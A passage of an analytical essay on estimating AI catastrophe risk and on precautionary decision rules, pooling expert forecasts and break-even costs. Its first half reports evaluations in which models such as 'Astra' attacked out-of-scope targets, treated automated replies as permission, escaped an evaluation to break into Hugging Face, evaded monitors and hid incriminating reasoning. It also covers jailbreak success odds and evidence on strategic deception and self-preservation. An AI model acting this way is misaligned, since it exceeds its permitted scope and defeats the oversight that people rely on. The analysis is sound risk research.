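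1 − (1 − *a* × *b* × *c*)ᴺ.

AISI's result is evidence about *a*. To illustrate the effect of *c* with invented figures, suppose that one in a million of a billion tasks produces a harmful attempt that gets past the safeguards, making about 1,000 such attempts. The probability of catastrophe is then about 0.001% if *c* is one in 100 million, and about 9.5% if *c* is one in 10,000. Nobody has measured *c*, because no such attempt has led to a catastrophe and nobody could run the experiment.

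The other quantities are hard to measure too. AISI's main worry about its 29.2% figure is that Astra may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently. A model might attack more readily if it concludes that nothing is real, or less readily if it concludes that someone is assessing it, so the figure is neither an upper nor a lower limit on what Astra would do in ordinary use. More realistic tests would help. Souly (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, describes simulated tasks that none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from real deployment.

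The rate also depends on details of the exercise. Astra often sent requests for permission before attacking and received an automated reply to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. A human supervisor might have refused. But when AISI rewrote the instructions to state exactly what was in scope, Astra still occasionally attacked other targets.

Published rates of misbehaviour for Sol range from 6.3% to 56%. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that AISI found in July that Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of its cybersecurity tests. AISI counted any prohibited or out-of-scope action taken to achieve the goal as cheating. The 56% comes from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI gave its models very hard security tasks and measured how often they tried to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. Astra never tried this, so it looks much safer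 than Sol in OpenAI's test, but it looks much more dangerous than Sol in AISI's.

OpenAI based its test on a known failure from July, when agents running one of its internal evaluations escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A model can learn to avoid one kind of misbehaviour and still engage in another, though nobody has shown that this explains the reversal. AISI warns that a full assessment would have to find failures that earlier models never displayed, and says nobody yet knows how to do that.

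Safeguards should make *b* much smaller than it was in AISI's exercise, where the filters were off. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving prohibited help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for Sol. But if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried twenty times would have about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI has further filters and monitors behind the refusals. However, its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra can sometimes evade the monitors when testers instruct it to, and is less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating reasoning, so we can't assume that a safeguard measured on one model will work as well on the next.

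The *N* tasks also aren't independent. Millions of conversations may involve copies of the same model, so if one copy has a dangerous flaw, all of them do. The formula could then be badly wrong even if every input were an accurate average.

### Incidents outside the simulation

In another set of AISI tests in 2026, comprising 122 runs of seven models, agents with access to the open internet took what AISI calls "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". AISI had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, but hadn't explicitly told them how they could use it. OpenAI reports this as a possible contributing cause. Sol took two unsanctioned actions. In October AISI published a further investigation of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an attack of its own.

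In July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during misconfigured tests. In September, the Australian prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government statistics portal. These cases strengthen the argument that the threat is realistic enough for Gardiner's principle, because they make the early steps of a loss of control much harder to dismiss as fantasy. We can't use them to calculate how often such breaches occur, because nobody has published the number of comparable runs in which agents stayed within their limits.

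The test results are more useful for estimating the risk of smaller disasters. Insurers now have an early record for estimating how often AI agents will damage a company's computers, but it contains no information about how a break-in might lead to the death of a tenth of humanity.

The most impressive result came in December on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI had spent five months building, with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. Like the participants in the forecasting tournament, AISI's testers underestimated these systems, even though they had worked closely with them for years.

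Twelve successes in twelve attempts leave some uncertainty about the true success rate, since a model with a 78% rate would have about a one in twenty chance of the same result. The differences between the test and real networks matter more. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that the models' safeguards were off, no security team was there to respond, and the network was small and unlike most companies' systems. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* explains that a configuration error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. However, AISI thinks the models' real capabilities probably exceed what it observed. The UK's cybersecurity agency told organisations to reassess their defences, but Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive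 Capabilities* quotes the agency's deputy technology chief as saying that the results don't prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

These results can change a probability of catastrophe that somebody already has, though they don't supply one. Suppose an official puts the probability at 1%. If she thinks the year's results were twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one, she should raise it to about 2%, and if ten times as likely, to about 9%. A colleague who thinks the results were equally likely in both worlds has no reason to change his estimate. The size of the update depends on what each of them thinks early misbehaviour indicates about later systems, and the experts and superforecasters already disagreed about that.

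### "Cannot rule out" and "very low"

Developers know more about their models than outsiders do, and they publish judgements of how dangerous those models are. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not "rule out" that Astra had reached the level it calls Critical. A model reaches this level if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

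This statement was about what Astra could do, not how likely it was to do harm. Even as a claim about capability it was very weak, since someone who can't rule something out might think it 5% or 95% likely. OpenAI nevertheless paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. In effect, the company was following a narrowed precautionary principle.

By 1 September, OpenAI had run more tests and believed that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. Settling this question about capability took 25 days, and it is a good example of waiting for better information while precautions are in place. But OpenAI also concluded that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" for release, which is harder to settle by testing the model further.

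OpenAI gave no number for the remaining risk, but "sufficiently" implies a limit. If the company would accept at most a one in 10,000 chance of some disaster, for example, it has to believe that the actual chance is no higher. It can't consistently believe this and also hold that nobody can put an upper bound on the probability. Because OpenAI doesn't state its limit, outsiders can't tell whether they would accept it or whether the evidence shows that the risk is below it.

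Anthropic rates the risk from its models in words. In a report on Claude Opus 4.6, it argued that the risk of the model's own actions contributing significantly to a later catastrophe was "very low but not negligible". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, published in June, rates the model's alignment risk as very low, though higher than for previous Sonnet models. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi notes that the July rating for that model was very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview. The system card for Opus 5.5, released in September, rates misalignment risk as "low".

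These ratings rank the models without showing how far apart they are. A risk could rise from one in a million to one in 1,000 and arguably still count as "very low", but if the catastrophe is human extinction, the expected deaths would rise from 8,000 to eight million. If developers tied each phrase to a range of probabilities, as climate scientists do, readers could see that difference, and whether the change from "very low" to "low" was large enough to affect any decision.

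If we accept Anthropic's ratings, Sunstein's stricter uncertainty condition isn't met for the models they cover, because "very low" is at least a rough upper bound. But we can infer little from one model's rating about the next model or about other companies' models. A government worried about AI development over the next fifty years can't estimate the risk by adding up the ratings of this year's models.

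Gardiner's condition could be met even for a rated model if we have reason to sharply discount the rating. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that the "very low" risk rating rested partly on behavioural measures that may not capture what they are supposed to, that the model may have recognised the tests, and that the AI judges closely resembled it. Anthropic also wrote no new risk report for Opus 4.8, on the grounds that it was no more capable than Mythos Preview. The paper doesn't claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe, and reasons to doubt a low rating aren't evidence that the risk is high. But a company that wants to sell a model has an obvious interest in rating it safe, so we have reason to want the evidence as well as the rating.

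OpenAI relied partly on a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks from its own staff, in which monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* bluntly objects to drawing conclusions about a model's alignment from rates on mundane tasks. The objection is fair if the worst behaviour would appear only in rare situations, such as a real chance to escape supervision. Even a perfect record over 54,000 tasks would be consistent with a failure rate of about one in 18,000, and people might give a popular model far more than 18,000 tasks in a day. Six days after release, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

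### Grading the evidence

If neither tests nor developers can supply a trustworthy estimate of the risk, regulators could grade the evidence instead. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) grade 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI system escape human control. Three of the researchers independently judged whether each study measured the property in question, covered all of it, and produced a result that would carry over to real use. They settled disagreements by majority vote.

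A study that failed badly on any of these counts as "speculative". One with mostly cautionary marks makes the property "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible", depending on what it found, and one with mostly good marks makes it "highly" so. Since the marks are partly subjective, Uuk and colleagues also worked out what stricter and more lenient judges might have concluded:

| Property | Strict | Actual grade | Lenient |
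|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic deception | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |
| Acting autonomously towards goals | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |
| Persuasion, self-preservation, exploiting flawed rewards, learning the wrong goal | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible |
| Copying itself to other computers | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
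| Awareness of its own situation | Highly implausible | Weakly implausible | Weakly plausible |

"Weakly plausible" means that the evidence points towards the property but has serious limitations, so the probability could be 5% or 80%. Uuk and colleagues don't calculate an overall figure for loss of control, because nobody has a tested model of how the eight properties combine. This avoids the weaknesses of the survival-stories formula, but leaves regulators without a figure to compare with a break-even probability.

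Oddly, the grading rules never let weak studies add up to a higher grade. For strategic deception, four weak results support the property, one counts against it, and two are speculative. If we ignore the speculative results, let each of the others double or halve the odds, and assume their errors are independent, someone who started at 50% would end at about 89%. Under the grading rules, even forty weak supporting studies would make deception only weakly plausible. This is partly justified, since many of the experiments used similarly artificial situations and may share the same mistakes. But a regulator who looked only at the grade wouldn't know how much evidence had accumulated.

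The grades also describe models available up to mid-2025. The most doubtful property was a model's awareness of its own situation, but by September 2026 AISI considered simulation awareness the main limitation of its Astra results. In some runs, Astra's reasoning included a note that the reply to its request for permission was probably automated. None of the 19 studies scored well on whether its findings would carry over to real use. The incidents on the open internet provide some evidence about real use, although they were accidents and not controlled experiments. For the most dangerous properties, researchers may never be able to gather such evidence responsibly, because the most realistic test of whether a system can escape would give it a real chance to do so.

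Uuk and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle but recommend a modest response. They want regulators to fund better tests, independent assessments and incident reporting, without diverting resources from dangers backed by stronger evidence. Grading the evidence works well for this purpose, because weak evidence of a catastrophic danger is a good reason to look for more. It is much less useful to a government deciding whether to pay for a long pause in AI development.

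### Pricing a story

*Dark Speculation* proposes a way to produce the missing numbers. It divides disasters into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those that nobody has thought of. One team writes a detailed story about an imagined disaster. A separate group of insurance underwriters then estimates how likely the disaster is over a given period and how much damage it would do, and updates its estimates as real events occur. The team publishes the story with the underwriters' figures and starts on another, so each round moves a disaster out of the unimagined category.

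The model for this is an exercise by the US government's terrorism insurance programme about a radioactive car bomb in Atlanta. The government specifies the street corner, the hour and the wind, and asks insurers to estimate their losses, but not how likely the attack is. Underwriters may be very good at estimating the medical claims from a contaminated district without being any better than other people at predicting whether terrorists will contaminate it. The exercise is therefore a good precedent for estimating damage, but not for estimating probability, which is the disputed part of the proposal.

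A detailed story still has advantages over simply asking whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100. Its readers all estimate the probability of the same event, and the details can show where someone might have stopped it. Each added detail can only make the story less probable, which should keep people from overestimating its probability because it is vivid. The combined probability of all the stories will be too low if they omit disasters nobody has imagined, whereas omitting unimagined ways to survive made the estimate of catastrophe based on survival stories too high.

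In the simplest version, the expected loss is the frequency of a disaster multiplied by its average damage. If underwriters thought an AI-assisted attack on a power grid would happen once in 200 years and cost $40 billion, they would expect an average loss of $200 million a year. A government could compare that figure with the cost of better defences. The 2026 tests would help with such estimates. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 for breaking into AISI's simulated network suggests that the expense alone wouldn't deter many attackers.

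The method suits extinction much less well. It assumes a finite average loss, so underwriters would have to put a finite value on humanity's whole future. They would also have no earlier extinctions to correct their estimates against, so if two groups put the probability of the same scenario at one in a million and one in 100, an agency couldn't tell which estimate deserved more weight.

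## One decision worked through: when disagreement among estimates matters

If an agency's underwriters disagreed about whether the probability of a disaster was one in a million or one in 100, the agency would face deep uncertainty under a well-known definition. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) applies the term when analysts "do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on" at least one of three things: the right model of the future, the probabilities, or how to value the outcomes. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* uses nearly the same wording.

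The word "or" makes this condition easy to meet. Two ministers who put the probability of extinction from AI at 0.38% and 3%, each with excellent reasons, would face deep uncertainty if neither could persuade the other. Gardiner's condition would also require a reason to sharply discount those figures. Sunstein's strictest version would require that nobody could assign any probability.

Lempert and colleagues use deep uncertainty to decide how to analyse a problem, and they respond to it by looking for strategies that do reasonably well in many plausible futures. They don't propose a precautionary principle, so anyone who concludes from disagreement about the probability that we should guard against the worst case needs a further argument. That argument is often unnecessary, because people who disagree about the probability can still agree about the decision.

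### Four prices for one precaution

Suppose a government can take a precaution that would halve the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100. Call that probability *p*, and let *c* be the precaution's cost as a share of the loss that extinction would cause. The expected loss is *p* without the precaution and *p*/2 + *c* with it, so the precaution is worth taking when

*p* > 2*c*.

The precaution removes only half the risk, so the break-even probability is twice the cost as a share of the loss. For costs of 0.1%, 0.6%, 3% and 7%, the break-even probabilities are 0.2%, 1.2%, 6% and 14%.

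These costs are enormous. If the government counts only the eight billion people now alive and values each life at $1 million, extinction would be a loss of $8,000 trillion, and 0.1% of that is $8 trillion. A safety rule that cost $10 billion and halved the risk would break even at a probability of one in 400,000. Both ministers' estimates are more than a thousand times higher, so their disagreement is no reason to hesitate over that rule. It matters only for something like a long worldwide pause, where *c* has to include every benefit people would lose, such as cures that arrive too late.

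The ministers' figures are the tournament's median forecasts for extinction by 2100, 0.38% from superforecasters and 3% from AI experts. The government could take their ordinary average, which is 1.69%. It could also take the *geometric mean of odds*. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. Multiplying the two groups' odds and taking the square root gives

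√(0.0038/0.9962 × 0.03/0.97) ≈ 0.01086,

which is a probability of about 1.07%.

A third approach keeps a range of probabilities and judges each option by its worst expected result across that range. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart 2025) calls this cautious rule Γ-maximin, and Elga admitted that his argument about sharp credences does not defeat it. If the government uses the middle half of the AI experts' forecasts as its range, 0.25% to 12%, both options have their worst expected result at 12%. The expected loss there is 12% without the precaution and 6% + *c* with it, so the government should pay up to 6% of the loss for the precaution.

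| Basis for the decision | Cost 0.1% | Cost 0.6% | Cost 3% | Cost 7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median, 0.38% | Take it | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Geometric mean of odds, 1.07% | Take it | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Average, 1.69% | Take it | Take it | Refuse | Refuse |
| AI experts' median, 3% | Take it | Take it | Refuse | Refuse |
| Cautious rule, 0.25% to 12% | Take it | Take it | Take it | Refuse |
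| Plain maximin, no probabilities | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

Everyone who uses a probability agrees about the cheapest and the most expensive versions. At a cost of 3%, both medians are below the break-even probability, so any compromise between them is too. The two groups disagree only about the 0.6% version, where the verdict depends on the formula used to pool their estimates. The formula matters only if the cost is between about 0.54% and 0.85% of the loss. The choice between pooling and the cautious rule matters over a much wider range, from 0.85% to 6%.

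The cautious rule's result for the 3% version is less secure than it looks. Lempert and colleagues compare strategies by their *regret*, which is how much worse a strategy does than the best one available. If the true probability is 12%, a government that refuses the precaution does worse by 3% of the loss. If it is 0.25%, a government that takes the precaution does worse by 2.875% of the loss. Taking the precaution therefore has only a slightly smaller maximum regret, and a slightly higher price would make refusing it the better choice by this measure.

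Plain maximin rejects the precaution at any price, because extinction remains possible with it and society would also have paid for it. If the cost doesn't matter once everyone is dead, the worst outcomes are equal, and the natural tie-breaker is to compare the next worst. Surviving after paying is worse than surviving without paying, so maximin still rejects the precaution, even if it costs one dollar and cuts the risk from 12% to one in a billion. People who think disagreement justifies precaution should therefore prefer the cautious rule, which at least responds to a reduction in probability.

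Stewart notes that the cautious rule and maximin coincide when we can't exclude any probabilities. In this example they differ because we assumed that the precaution halves the risk. If the government can't rule out that the precaution does nothing, its worst expected loss with the precaution is 12% + *c*, and the cautious rule rejects it for any *c* above zero. So even the cautious case for precaution relies on a judgement about probability, namely that the precaution reduces the risk.

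How well the measure works can matter more than which group is right. On the experts' median, the 0.6% version is worth taking if it removes more than a fifth of the risk. On the average of the two medians, it has to remove more than about 36%. On the superforecasters' median, it isn't worth taking even if it is certain to prevent extinction. Sarma and colleagues complain that a forecast of a 20% chance doesn't help an official judge whether a particular policy would change that chance. They want forecasters to estimate outcomes under different policies, which would help more here than a more precise estimate of the overall risk.

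### Combining the estimates

A Bayesian would say that disagreement among estimates does not require a special rule, because other people's estimates are evidence. Suppose an official's own estimate is 0.38% and she learns that thoughtful AI experts say 3%. They may have noticed something she missed, so she should move her estimate towards theirs by an amount that depends on how much she trusts them. She then has a single probability and can weigh costs and benefits in the ordinary way.

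But there is no agreed way to work out how far she should move. Dietrich and List, in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, compare three families of formula and find that each satisfies different axioms and suits different conditions. They think a weighted average can be justified as a fair procedure but not as a way of getting closer to the truth. Geometric and multiplicative pooling can both be justified as ways of getting closer to the truth, and the choice between them depends partly on the information behind the opinions.

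One argument against averaging the two groups' probabilities is that the result depends on whether we average before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose both groups learn something that is ten times as likely in a world heading for extinction as in a safe one. The superforecasters should go from 0.38% to 3.7% and the experts from 3% to 23.6%, which average to 13.6%. If we average first and then update, 1.69% becomes 14.7%. The geometric mean of the odds gives 9.8% in either order.

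A defender of averaging can reasonably reply that the official should also change how much she trusts each group. The experts thought the evidence was more likely to appear than the superforecasters did, so its appearance counts slightly in the experts' favour. If she shifts her weights towards them to reflect this, the average is 14.7% in either order.

As with Bates's forecasts, the case for averaging is clearest when she thinks exactly one of the two estimates is right and has no idea which. *Average probabilities, not log odds* describes someone in roughly this position, who knows nothing about a subject and hears 1% from one expert and 10% from another. The average is 5.5%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives a probability of about 3.2%.

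The geometric mean of odds has tended to score better on large sets of ordinary forecasting questions. That is some reason to use it, but none of those questions was about extinction, and a single overconfident forecast can distort the result. Seven participants in the tournament answered exactly zero, and if we pooled all the forecasts this way, any one of those answers would make the result zero.

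Multiplicative pooling assumes that people have separate evidence, and it can give a result outside the range of their estimates. If both groups started at 0.1% and independently found evidence that raised their estimates to 0.38% and 3%, someone with both sets of evidence should be at about 10.5%. If both started at 50% and independently found reassuring evidence that lowered them to those same estimates, she should be at about 0.012%. The first figure would justify paying 3% of the loss, and the second wouldn't justify even 0.1%. Neither case fits the tournament well, because its participants spent months sharing their evidence. But they show that we can't combine two estimates without knowing where people started and what they learned separately.

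Pooling can also produce a range instead of a single number. *Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew, 2025) includes methods that combine people's opinions into an imprecise probability. With such a method, the official could hear all the evidence about other people's views and still end up with a range.

The choice of formula matters less than this might suggest, because the official also has to choose weights, and equal weights have no special status. The 0.6% version is worth taking if the experts get at least 31% of the weight under the ordinary average, or about 55% under the geometric mean of odds.

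Superforecasters underestimated AI progress by more than the experts did, which is a reason to give the experts more than half the weight. At 60%, both formulas favour the precaution. She can defend that weighting with evidence more easily than she can defend a choice of formula.

No set of weights can correct an error that both groups share. As *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* points out, combining forecasts may not improve accuracy if most forecasters share the same biases. If both medians were ten times too high, the correct average would be 0.169%, and even the cheapest version of the precaution would cost too much.

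### Informed disagreement and noise

Not all disagreement deserves the same weight. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2018), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, separate the probability of a claim from the confidence that an analyst's estimate deserves, and they divide confidence into three parts:

- **Reliability of the evidence:** how far the estimate rests on evidence about the case and not on what the analyst already believed.
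- **Range of reasonable opinion:** how widely plausible estimates differ.
- **Responsiveness to new information:** how much the estimate is likely to change if people keep studying the question.

Their example of useful disagreement is the search for Osama bin Laden. The head of the CIA's bin Laden team put the chance that he was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, at 95%, while the agency's deputy director, Michael Morell, put it at 60%. President Obama asked why they differed. Morell explained that the counterterrorism officials trusted their methods because of recent successes, whereas his own work on Iraq's supposed weapons had made him wary of circumstantial evidence. Obama could then consider whether this case was more like the recent successes or more like Iraq, which was more useful than averaging the two estimates to get 77.5%.

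By contrast, when members of the public estimated the probability of human extinction, their median answer was 5% or one in 15 million, depending on the form of the question. That gap is not evidence about extinction, and a government has no reason to become more cautious because of a disagreement that a different questionnaire would remove.

The tournament's disagreement is more like the one about Abbottabad, because we can trace part of it to a cause. When the organisers asked participants to assume that AGI would exist by 2070, the medians rose to 1% for superforecasters and 6% for AI experts. An official who is confident that AGI will arrive by then should start from those figures. Their average is 3.5% and their geometric mean of odds is about 2.5%. The 0.6% version is worth taking on either formula, so finding out what people disagreed about means she doesn't have to choose between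 the formulas for this decision.

She can't trace all of it. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, still disagree substantially about AI timelines and risk. Narayanan and Kapoor, citing Friedman and Zeckhauser, conclude that forecasts of AI extinction do poorly on two of the three parts of confidence, the evidence and the range of opinion.

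The third part matters for timing. Suppose the official thinks 0.38% and 3% are equally likely to be right, and she could find out which is right before deciding on the 0.6% version. If she learned it was 0.38%, she would skip the precaution and save a net 0.41% of the loss. There is a 50% chance of that, so the information is worth about 0.2% of the loss, or $16 trillion on the earlier valuation. That would justify a vast research programme if research could settle the question.

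But months of argument hardly changed the forecasters' minds. Friedman and Zeckhauser observe that when further study is unlikely to change an estimate in time, there is less reason to delay, however speculative the estimate is. By the spring of 2011, American officials had run out of practical ways to learn who was in the compound, and every week of waiting gave the occupants a chance to leave. Obama ordered the raid. In 2007, President Bush had declined to bomb a Syrian nuclear reactor even though analysts were virtually certain that it had a military purpose. The reactor was years from producing material for a weapon, so he had time to keep watching. Whether AI is more like the compound or the reactor depends on how much tests of new systems will reveal and how soon a dangerous one might arrive.

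Officials seem to treat these considerations separately from probability. Friedman and Zeckhauser gave 223 national security professionals hypothetical decisions, such as whether to raid a building where hostages might be held. They varied the probability that the hostages were there, the quality of the evidence, the amount of disagreement, and whether more study could change the estimate. Each of the last three, which are parts of confidence, influenced the answers separately. This is evidence about how officials think, but it doesn't show that disagreement should influence them.

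### Does disagreement prove too much?

A rule triggered by disagreement alone would be open to abuse, since anyone can publish a dissenting estimate. Lempert and colleagues expect people in long-term policy disputes to choose whatever probabilities best support the position they already favour for ideological or financial reasons. They take this as a reason not to base policy on such probabilities, but it is also a reason not to base policy on the resulting disagreement.

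The cautious rule is especially easy to exploit if the range includes everyone's estimate. One person who put the probability of extinction at 99% would oblige the government to pay up to 49.5% of the loss for a precaution that halved that probability. Using the middle half of the experts' forecasts prevents this, since a single extreme answer among about 30 would barely move the upper quartile. But it ignores the most worried quarter of the experts, who may be right. If the top of the range were 20% instead of 12%, the rule would require the government to take even the 7% version. The official needs a reason other than a count of opinions for drawing the line where she does.

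Disagreement can also count against action. Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that most American criminal trials require a unanimous jury, so one juror with doubts can prevent a conviction. Disagreement there is a reason for the state to hold back, whereas a precautionary rule triggered by disagreement would make it a reason for the state to step in. Which response is right depends on which mistake we would rather risk, and we can't work that out from the disagreement itself.

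The benefits of AI are in dispute as well. Stewart asks whether slowing AI research would help prevent human extinction or would delay large improvements in millions of lives. Suppose people agree that the precaution halves the risk but disagree about how much society would sacrifice, with estimates from 0.6% to 7% of the loss from a catastrophe. Under the cautious rule, the government must assume the worst about both the risk and the sacrifice. The worst expected loss is 12% without the precaution and 6% + 7% = 13% with it, so the government should refuse. If everyone had agreed on a sacrifice of 3%, it should have accepted. Disagreement about the sacrifice was therefore enough to reverse the verdict that disagreement about the danger had favoured.

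A defender of precaution can answer that the two disputes needn't be equally wide or equally well informed, since economists have some experience of estimating what a delayed technology costs and nobody has experience of extinction. That may be true, but it is a claim about the reliability of the estimates, so the defender is again relying on something like Gardiner's condition. Informed and persistent disagreement can support the claim that estimates are unreliable, but it can't replace that claim.

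### Precautionary rules and consistency

In 2006, Martin Peterson proved that certain precautionary rules conflict with other plausible principles of choice, and Stewart shows that the conflicts remain under weaker assumptions. Some defenders of precaution hope that deep uncertainty will protect their principle from this charge of inconsistency. Critics replied to Peterson that in the cases that matter, people can't always compare probabilities or say which outcome is better, but Stewart's argument doesn't assume that they can.

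Under one of the rules, if two options are equally likely to lead to catastrophe, either is acceptable. Suppose policy A brings a 2% chance of extinction and a 1% chance of a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity, while policy B brings a 1% chance of extinction and a 2% chance of the smaller disaster. Each has a 3% chance of catastrophe, so the rule permits both. But it is also plausible that, other things being equal, we should prefer the option that makes the worse outcome less likely, which would permit only B. A defender of precaution can avoid this conflict by giving up the rule, as Stewart concedes in a footnote.

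The other conflict is harder to escape. A weaker rule forbids an option if it is sufficiently more likely than the alternative to lead to catastrophe and neither chance is negligible. This contradicts the view that, in at least one such case, people may accept the greater chance for the sake of something else they value. In the worked decision, refusing the precaution doubles the chance of extinction. If doubling counts as "sufficiently more likely", the rule requires the government to pay 7% of the loss, or any other price, so anyone who thinks some price is too high has to reject the rule. Disagreement about the probability doesn't help, because the precaution halves the risk on both the superforecasters' and the experts' estimates.

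Stewart's result doesn't rule out every form of precaution, and the article suggests a way to combine caution with trade-offs. The government first discards any option that isn't best at some probability in its range, then applies the cautious rule to whatever is left. With a range from 0.25% to 12%, the first step is enough to accept the cheapest version of the precaution, which is worth taking at every probability in the range, and to reject the most expensive, which is worth taking at none. At costs of 0.6% and 3%, taking the precaution and forgoing it both remain after the first step, and the cautious rule then selects taking it. A government that followed this procedure would use the worst probability only when the break-even probability lay inside its range.
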